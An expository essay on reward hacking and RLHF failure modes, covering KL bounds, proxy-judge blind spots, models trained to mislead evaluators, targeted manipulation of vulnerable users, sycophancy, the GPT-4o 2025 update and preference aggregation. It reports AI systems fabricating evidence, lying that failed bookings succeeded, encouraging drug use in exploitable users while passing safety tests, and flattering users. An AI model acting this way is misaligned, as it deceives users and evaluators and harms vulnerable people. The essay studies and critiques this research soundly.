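These numbers can't all be right if taken literally. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the probability of any event, such as a correct answer, differs between two distributions by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The probability of a correct answer can therefore differ from the reference policy's by at most 6.0 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.00725, and by at most 2.2 points at 0.00093. The true accuracies at steps 15 and 45 can thus be at most 8.2 points apart, but the measured accuracies differ by 16.7 points.

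Chance may account for part of the excess. Correct answers fell from 42 to 28 out of 84 in a single training run, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. A more likely explanation is that the reported KL divergence is per token rather than per answer. Training software commonly logs it per token, and Sahoo and Shenk don't state which they report. For an answer of 140 tokens, about the length early in their run, 0.00725 per token adds up to roughly 1 per answer. That is about the same as the KL divergence of best-of-6, and Pinsker's inequality would then allow the whole drop.

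So the study is good evidence that a small KL figure can be falsely reassuring, but only weak evidence that a model can deteriorate this much while hardly changing. Anyone setting a KL limit needs to know whether it applies per token or per answer, because a per-token amount that looks harmless can add up to a large total over a long response.

The study's proxy also differed from those in the other experiments because Sahoo and Shenk wrote it as a formula, without using anyone's preferences. It rewards the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to rise at first. The result doesn't show how soon a learned reward model would fail.

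By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, mainly because many responses lacked a final answer. The instructions asked for "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" on the last line. Because the proxy rewarded length, responses grew until they hit the 256-token limit, and the share with a final answer fell from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 answers that remained, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. That sample is too small to show that legal ability improved, but there is no sign that it declined.

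### Blind spots that judge and proxy share

In the 2022 experiments, the gold model and its proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made the same mistakes, which comparing their scores would not reveal. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The covariance identity shows which way such a bias runs. Write the gold score as $G = U + E$, where $U$ is what people actually value and $E$ is the gold model's own error. As optimisation strength increases, the gold score changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(G, r)$, and true value changes at the rate

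$$\mathrm{Cov}(U, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(G, r) - \mathrm{Cov}(E, r)$$

If the proxy has learned the gold model's errors, $\mathrm{Cov}(E, r)$ is positive and true value is lower than the gold score suggests. At the peak of the gold curve, $\mathrm{Cov}(G, r)$ is zero, so true value must already be falling. Shared errors therefore make the experimental results too optimistic, because the gold score peaks later than true value and then declines less steeply.

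Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, it selected "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness that lets water in, which got 0.55. The second answer scored higher, though anyone who knows the riddle would say that the extra optimisation made the answer much worse.

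The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The gold model may penalise something that people don't mind, such as an unusual layout, and a small proxy may fail to learn the penalty. Optimisation could then lower the gold score without harming people, and $\mathrm{Cov}(E, r)$ would be negative. Only the judge has this kind of error, so it is a separate concern from shared blind spots.

Later experiments make it unlikely that the shared architecture caused the rise and fall. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with human labels and GPT-4 as the judge. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama judge with Qwen proxies, and their data law still held. But reward models from different families can still share errors. For instance, they can all learn a preference for long answers from the human choices they are trained on.

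## What happens when the approval of real people is optimised

When people supply the feedback, optimisation can exploit two gaps. The first is between the reward model's score and people's approval. A model that exploits this gap produces answers that score highly but that people reject, and a developer can notice this by reading a few of them. The second gap is between people's approval and whether an answer is correct or good for the person who asked. This one is harder to notice because the answers mislead the same people who check them.

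### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real evaluators to look for the second gap on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, based on the APPS programming problems, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests.

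The reading task used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained with PPO in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task, the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitates how people check code, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

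Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
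|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares results on the same problems. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

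The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The effect was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors once the model had been trained. The trained reading model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

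### The missing stories

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports, from an inspection of the code, that training cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given the passage at all. In reruns of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

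The covariance identity predicts that optimising a score computed without the passage harder will barely change correctness, because such a score can barely covary with correctness. A lower β would therefore not have taught the model to answer correctly. The score can covary with how convincing an argument sounds, so optimising it makes arguments more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored only the truncation, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the full passage.

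Wen and colleagues told their critics that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. That is true of some real work. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour, and the evaluators had three minutes. But the paper presents its set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage, so its reading results are better evidence about feedback given without the source than about RLHF in general.

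The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would be more persuasive than before. Even if they were, the overall effect could be good. Suppose evaluators accepted 70% of the repaired model's wrong answers, as in the original experiment, compared with 47% before training. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that evaluators accepted would still fall from 24% of all answers to 20%. A reader who saw only the acceptance rates for wrong answers would conclude that training had made the model more misleading, even though evaluators would be misled less often.

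The programming result has held up better. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check. But nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits, and the reward also had an obvious weakness, since two simple tests can't catch most bugs.

### Feedback from the users themselves

Paid evaluators usually rate conversations they took no part in, whereas users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging answers about their own lives, and the model can learn something about them from what they write. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when training rewards users' approval. Language models simulated the users and produced the ratings, because repeatedly training a model on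 real people's reactions to harmful advice would have been expensive and hard to justify.

In one experiment, researchers put a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into four kinds of conversation with simulated users. After each round, they used KTO, a method similar to DPO that works with single ratings instead of pairs, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. When every simulated user had an exploitable weakness, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error and rated honest reports of failure badly.

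Because not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy conversations exploitable and included hints about their character in the background text. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The exponential formula shows why so small a share can be enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the rarity of that kind of user doesn't matter at the optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives harmful encouragement 1% of the time to everyone. Exploitable users rate it 1 and proper advice 0, and all other users do the reverse. At β = 5:

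| | Harmful encouragement before | Harmful encouragement after |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable users (2%) | 1% | 60% |
| Other users (98%) | 1% | 0.007% |
| All users | 1% | 1.2% |

The overall rate hardly moves, so an evaluation that samples ordinary users would find almost nothing wrong. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, their ratings would average out in favour of proper advice, and the harmful answers would nearly disappear for everyone. What makes the targeting possible is information about the rater, which a model usually lacks when paid evaluators supply the feedback. (Real training also has to come across enough exploitable users to learn from, which the formula ignores.)

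In the experiments, models trained on user feedback often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking conversations the trained model switched from lying about successful bookings to subtler attempts to talk the user out of travelling.

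How far this carries over to real users depends on whether some of them reward bad advice as the simulation assumed. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, and their 2% result supports this. But the simulation also set how easy these users were to identify and how consistently they rated, and no one has checked either against real ratings.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

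Sycophancy here has the narrow meaning of agreeing with a user's false belief. A slight, widely shared preference for being agreed with can be enough to produce it, even if the model doesn't exploit anyone's particular weakness.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, gives the exact condition. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting answers. The exponential formula multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, so optimisation increases sycophancy exactly when

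$$m_1 > m_0$$

At small β, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the difference between these averages equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Whether sycophancy rises or falls therefore depends only on pairs with one answer of each kind.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters consider all agreeing answers equally good and all correcting answers equally good. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of pairs containing one of each, the reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for correcting by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If they prefer the correcting answer in 55% of these pairs, the difference is −0.20.

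| β | Agreement when raters favour it 55:45 | Agreement when raters favour correction 55:45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

Optimisation turns a preference for agreement that is easily mistaken for noise in a small sample into near-universal agreement. The same optimisation almost eliminates sycophancy when the bias is the same size in the other direction.

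When answers vary more, the share of comparisons that agreeing answers win doesn't reliably predict whether optimisation will increase sycophancy. For example, agreeing answers might beat nine-tenths of the corrections 60% of the time, but beat the remaining tenth, which are excellent, only 1% of the time. They would then win 54% of all mixed pairs. But their average log-odds of winning would be slightly negative, because the few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins, so light optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

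As in Gans's example, rare answers can also reverse the direction in which agreement changes as β grows. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0 and 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2, but the other 1% are charming enough to score 1. If agreement starts at 20%, it falls to 16% at β = 3 and then rises to 32% at β = 5.

Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which would make users' own feedback riskier than that of independent raters.

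#### A penalty on agreement

The same analysis yields a correction. Subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the 55:45 example, the penalty λ is 0.20 at every β, which removes the raters' bias. In the example with the charming answer, λ is zero at β = 3, where optimisation was already reducing agreement, and 0.12 at β = 5. Whenever the penalty is positive, it returns agreement to the reference policy's rate, so it stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what was there before. The penalised policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy of all policies that don't increase agreement, but this doesn't prove that it preserves helpfulness.

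Shapira and colleagues derive this penalty but don't train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. To apply either penalty, a developer needs a detector for both explicit and tacit agreement. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, or the model will learn to contradict users who are right. The detector becomes part of the proxy, and strong optimisation can exploit its errors too.

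### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, is a well-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

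OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company's later, more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

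OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

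This can happen without any increase in optimisation strength. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.3 below correction, while the clicks score it 0.5 above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gap is −0.14. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is +0.02. For a reference policy that agrees 20% of the time, the rate of agreement at β = 20 is 1.5% under the first mixture and 27% under the second. (These weights are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

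Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease. It later said that it would add sycophancy evaluations and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when A/B tests look good.

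The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they counted the same kind of clicks that the new reward signal came from, so flattery raised scores on both.

This single case, which had no control group, shows that a major developer can release a model that users approve of in tests and that the developer soon judges harmful to some of them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because OpenAI made several at once and published no results from removing them one at a time. The explanation of the causes is hedged and comes from OpenAI itself. The case also provides no evidence that optimising an unchanged reward harder would have had the same effect, and the quick return to a more balanced version suggests that the problem was specific to this update. The case supports the simulations of Williams and colleagues by confirming that real users' clicks can reward agreement too much, but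 it doesn't confirm that a model learns to single out vulnerable people.

### Whether more training must mean more sycophancy

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking, including sycophancy, as the "inevitable consequence" of optimising a compressed version of human values. On this view, the problem should keep getting worse as models become more capable and optimisation gets stronger, unless something changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reviews studies that lend this some support. Several found more sycophancy after preference training and in larger models, but most of them observed finished models and couldn't isolate the cause.

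Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

They next applied best-of-n with the same reward models, which varies optimisation strength while everything else stays fixed. Sycophancy rose with n on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Compressing values into a single score may guarantee that the score has errors, but it doesn't determine their direction. Where the score favoured the truth, stronger optimisation made the model more truthful.

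A model was nevertheless more sycophantic over the full set of questions after PPO than before it. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most questions, because the size of the shift also depends on how likely the model already was to agree. At small β, the change in agreement is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap, where p is the initial probability of agreement. The same reward gap therefore moves the model more than five times as far when p is 50% as when it is 5%. A minority of questions can outweigh the rest in the average if p is closer to 50% on those questions. Shapira and colleagues don't establish that this explains the result.

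The same factor complicates any comparison between generations of models. If a newer, more heavily trained model is less sycophantic than its predecessor, that refutes the claim that more training always makes things worse. But it doesn't show that the reward has improved, because a model that starts out less sycophantic can end up less sycophantic under the same biased reward and optimisation. With the 55:45 bias towards agreement and β = 10, a model that starts out sycophantic 20% of the time ends at 65%, while one with enough factual knowledge to start at 0.1% ends at 0.7%.

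Developers also change the comparisons, the mixture of rewards, the standing instructions and the evaluations between releases, as OpenAI did after April 2025. Some now train on stated principles as well as people's choices. A decline in sycophancy would therefore be good evidence that developers can avoid the problem in practice, but weak evidence about the effect of β alone. It would also cover only the behaviour tested. The models that Williams and colleagues had trained to exploit vulnerable users passed the standard sycophancy tests.

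## Fitting many people's values into one objective that generalises

In the sycophancy examples, raters sometimes misjudged whether an answer was true. But many disagreements arise because people want different answers, even when each person knows exactly what they want. Somebody then has to decide what a single reward should represent. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons makes that decision without noticing, and can lose a lot of value before optimisation starts.

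### A narrow majority with a weak preference

Suppose 51% of people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always chooses the answer they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.04 higher than B's. Yet the average value is 0.306 for A and 0.745 for B.

The raters in this example represent the population perfectly, and none of them makes a mistake. More comparisons would measure the 51% more precisely, but they still wouldn't show how much each person cares.

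The example requires raters who are almost perfectly consistent. Suppose instead that people waver when two answers seem close in value, so that someone who values A above B by an amount d picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-kd})$. A larger k means more consistent choices. At k = 10, people in the first group pick A only 73% of the time, because they barely prefer it, while the second group picks B almost every time. A then wins 37% of all comparisons, and the pooled reward correctly ranks B first. For A to win overall, the first group must pick it at least 98% of the time, which requires a k of about 39.

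Wavering therefore shows how strongly people feel only if everyone rates with equal care. If the first group rates carefully (k = 50) and the second hurriedly (k = 5), A again wins 51% of comparisons. The pooled reward can't distinguish people who feel strongly from people who rate carefully.

### Average win rates and hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studies what a reward model learns when choices depend on hidden context, which is information the model isn't given, such as who the rater is, what they wanted the answer for, or which instructions they were following. It shows that the fitted reward ranks answers as the Borda count would. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival placed below it on each ballot.

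The reason is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's score is zero, which means that the model's predicted average win rate for the answer equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores must have the same order as the average win rates. (This assumes that each answer has its own free score and that the data cover all pairs evenly.)

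Average win rates depend on which rivals are present. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats each rival by a majority, but the reward model ranks B first. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A comes first. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether the comparisons include C, which is nobody's favourite. B may well be the better compromise, but the developer didn't choose it for that reason.

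The same paper's remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context may be affecting the choices. In tests on chatbots, using this information made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The developer still has to decide whose preferences should take priority.

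### How bad the pooled choice can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the policy that a method learns. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A method with a distortion of 5 might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility. They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency for everyone (k in the notation above).

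With two answers, one can find the worst case by hand. Suppose k = 10, and 95.3% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 4.7% value A at 0 and B at 1. The large group picks A only 52.5% of the time and the small group almost never does, but A still wins just over half of all comparisons. A's average utility is 0.0095, compared with 0.047 for B, a ratio of nearly 5. Making the large group's preference weaker, and the group correspondingly larger, raises the ratio to about k/2, which is the maximum for two answers if the method picks the answer that wins most comparisons.

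Gölz and colleagues prove that, with many possible answers, no method that learns from comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It uses no reward model and instead looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about k even without a KL constraint. With a KL constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in k or have no upper limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs of answers.

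These bounds all describe the worst-case population, so they don't predict the loss for real users. They do show that part of the loss comes from the comparisons themselves, so no training method can remove it. The rest comes from fitting a single reward to the comparisons, and a different method can avoid it.

### A separate reward for each group

Pooling also gives inaccurate predictions for small groups. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group that picks A over B 90% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks A 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 76%, which is 14 points off for the majority and 56 points off for the minority. The two groups' rates are 70 points apart, so the errors of any single prediction add up to at least 70 points, however much data is collected.

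Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which *Position* cites as the theoretical evidence that a single reward cannot capture all users. To address this, they use an algorithm that sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a reward to each group. They then train the model to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they reported win rates more than 16% higher on average than with ordinary RLHF, and more than 33% higher for minority groups, without worse results for the majority.

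Helping the worst-off group can make people worse off on average. In the 51/49 example, a policy that gives A about 45% of the time leaves both groups with 0.545, the highest possible minimum. Always giving B would leave the first group with 0.5 and the second with 1, so the egalitarian policy raises the first group's result by 0.045 and lowers the second's by 0.455. Some people would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, and preference comparisons can't settle the disagreement.

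The remedy also needs a common zero for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't supply. Shifting all of one group's rewards by a constant can change which group seems worst off. In the example, the egalitarian policy gives A 91% of the time if we subtract 0.5 from the first group's values, but never if we add 0.5. A developer therefore has to choose a zero, such as each group's average reward under the reference policy, and that choice partly decides who benefits.

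### Shared features and cyclic preferences

So far each answer has had its own score. A practical reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, which it can do only by using features they share with answers that raters have compared. For example, if raters preferred concise answers with sources, the model might learn to give a high score to a new answer that is also concise and cites sources.

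A reward model is usually a language model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, followed by a small component that turns the embedding into a score. Two answers with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that a richer embedding distinguishes more answers but also exposes more disagreements that no single score can express.

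Disagreements between people can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B in two-thirds of comparisons, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each choice equal the difference between two rewards, so the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero. Here they add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so no set of three rewards can reproduce these choices.

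Dong and colleagues measure a reward by its excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts the pooled choices than someone who knows all the true percentages. They split this exactly into two quantities:

- *Embedding loss* measures the information that disappears when the embedding treats different answers as the same.
- *Agreement cost* measures how far any remaining preferences are from those that the fitted scores imply.

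Their own small example has the same two-thirds cycle. Answer A has only a first feature, B has only a second, and C has both. An embedding that records only the first feature can't tell A from C. After averaging over what it can't distinguish, every comparison looks like a coin toss, so a constant reward fits perfectly. An embedding that records both features distinguishes all three answers and runs into the cycle. For the best reward in each case, with pairs drawn at random from the three answers, the losses are:

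| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The richer embedding has moved the loss from one column to the other without changing the total.

#### Whether a richer embedding can make the total worse

With an exact fit, the lowest achievable total can't rise when an embedding keeps all the old distinctions and adds new ones. For example, any reward that uses only the first feature is still available after a second is added, since it doesn't have to depend on the second. Dong and colleagues prove that one lower bound on the agreement cost rises as the embedding gets richer. The total doesn't have to rise as a result, because a quantity can fall while a lower bound on it rises.

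In their experiments, the total was nevertheless often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. The experiments used synthetic annotators with partly cyclic tastes and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human choices between chatbot answers). Embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased, as the decomposition suggests.

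The rise in the total needs another explanation, at least for the synthetic data, where each embedding contains the one before. Gradient descent may have stopped short of the best reward, which becomes harder to find as the number of separate scores grows. In the DPO version, the experimenters used the same policy for every embedding and averaged its implied rewards over answers that the embedding treats as equal. A rise in that version shows that this policy fits the finer distinctions badly, not that richer features make a worse fit unavoidable.

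Limited data are a familiar reason to prefer a coarser embedding. With 1,000 comparisons and five distinguishable kinds of answer, each kind appears in 400 comparisons on average. With 500 kinds, each appears in four, so its score will be mostly noise unless the model uses information from similar answers. This would be a trade-off between value coverage and generalisation, but the experiments didn't measure it, because they calculated the loss on the full datasets without holding out answers or varying the amount of data.

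Dong and colleagues also consider training the embedding and the reward together over several rounds, with each round shifting probability towards answers that scored well in the last. They prove that this process can settle only where all the remaining answers have equal rewards. This result depends on their update starting each round from the previous round's distribution. Ordinary RLHF has a fixed reference policy, so it can settle at an optimum where rewards still differ. In Dong and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the total loss increased over ten rounds of joint training.

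#### Prediction errors and bad outcomes

Excess loss measures how well a reward predicts pooled choices, not how well it serves people. In the 51/49 example with perfectly consistent raters, a reward gap of 0.04 predicts the pooled choices exactly, so the excess loss is zero, but the reward still ranks the wrong answer first.

The three-group cycle shows the opposite. Suppose each person values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last at 0. Every answer then has an average value of 0.5, and a constant reward represents this correctly even though it predicts the comparisons badly. Averages of people's utilities are numbers, so they can never form a cycle. Cycles make majority choices hard to predict with a score, but a score can still represent average welfare. However, comparisons may not contain enough information to find that score.

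How often majority cycles occur is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, but more annotators alone can't guarantee this. With three answers and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle approaches only about 9% however many people vote. A cycle is much more likely somewhere among thousands of possible answers, but a single one would add little to the average loss.

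### Representativeness, robustness and computation

*Position* makes a much stronger claim, that no tractable method can both represent a global population and be robust. It calls a policy representative if the policy's estimated average value to the population is within ε of the true average. It calls a policy robust if the average value stays above some minimum with probability at least 1 − δ over possible disturbances. A method is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial. According to the paper, global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples, whereas current systems use 1,000 to 10,000.

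These sample sizes don't follow from the definition. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the number of random people needed to estimate the average value of one fixed policy, when values lie between 0 and 1:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18,400 people. It doesn't include population size, so the number is the same for a city as for the world.

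A developer wants to choose among policies, not just assess one. If each person in the sample could rate every policy, the number of people needed would grow slowly with the number of policies. A sample of 87,500 people would be enough to estimate the average ratings of a million policies at once to the same accuracy, and about 1.2 million people would be enough for $10^{100}$ policies. But nobody can rate that many policies, so a reward model has to predict the missing ratings, and its errors may well be larger than the sampling error. The definition leaves out this problem of generalisation.

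A figure near 10 million does make sense for a stricter goal, which is to estimate a policy's average value separately in each of 200 countries, with 95% confidence that all 200 estimates are within 0.01. That takes about 45,000 people per country, or 9 million altogether, which is large but far from exponential. This goal is also closer to what most people mean by representation. Under the paper's own definition, a policy that always gives A in the 51/49 example counts as perfectly representative as long as the developer correctly estimates its average value at 0.306, because the definition requires only an accurate estimate of how people fare, even if half of them fare terribly.

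#### The assumption behind the exponential bound

*Position* also states that achieving both representativeness and robustness takes a number of operations of at least the order of

$$\frac{\kappa\, 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context and n is the size of the population. The paper doesn't define κ or derive the formula. As written, the formula also says that doubling the population halves the work, which is the reverse of what the paper argues.

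The closest thing to a derivation is a sketch about finding the policy that does best under its worst disturbance. If $d$ yes-or-no features describe a context, there are $2^d$ contexts. A developer who must guard against every context has to check them all if checking one reveals nothing about the others. The exponential growth comes from assuming a worst case with no structure. Real contexts have plenty of structure, since a model that answers a question properly in one wording will usually do so in a similar one.

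The paper's definition of robustness doesn't require such a guarantee. It asks for good performance with probability at least 1 − δ over disturbances, and random tests can check that. For δ = 0.001, about 3,000 randomly chosen disturbances with no failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Estimating the policy's average value to within 0.01 under all of them takes about 58,000 ratings each, or 175 million in total. That is a huge number, but it doesn't depend on d, whereas $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$. (The number of tests grows with 1/δ, so it exceeds the paper's formal limit for tractability, which allows only growth with the logarithm of 1/δ. It still isn't exponential in the complexity of the context.)

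Finding a good policy is harder than checking one and may be computationally hard for reasons that sampling doesn't address. An intelligent attacker also won't choose disturbances at random. These are good reasons to take the worst case seriously, but the robustness definition would have to include it explicitly, and a proof would have to show that no method can exploit similarities between contexts. The paper acknowledges that its worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty in specific settings.

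A smaller claim in the paper, that corrupting about 5% of annotations destroys robustness completely, has a similar problem. When ratings lie between 0 and 1, corrupting 5% of them can shift their average by at most 0.05. That exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 and would be enough to reverse a 51/49 vote, so it matters for close decisions, but it doesn't make every decision unreliable.

### Human feedback as a limited channel

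*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) examines how the people who give feedback limit the information it carries. A person compresses what they want into a judgement, then expresses that judgement as a label. Both steps lose information, so a label carries at most some number of bits, C, about what the person wants. An ordinary choice between two answers carries at most one bit.

The argument then supposes that there are M equally likely targets, meaning things the person might want, and that an answer that suits one target is a failure for all the others. By Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of M possibilities from limited information, the probability of failure is at least

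$$1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possible targets and one bit of feedback, the learner fails at least 80% of the time. Reducing the failure rate to 10% requires at least 8 bits. More complex values mean more possible targets, so they require more informative feedback.

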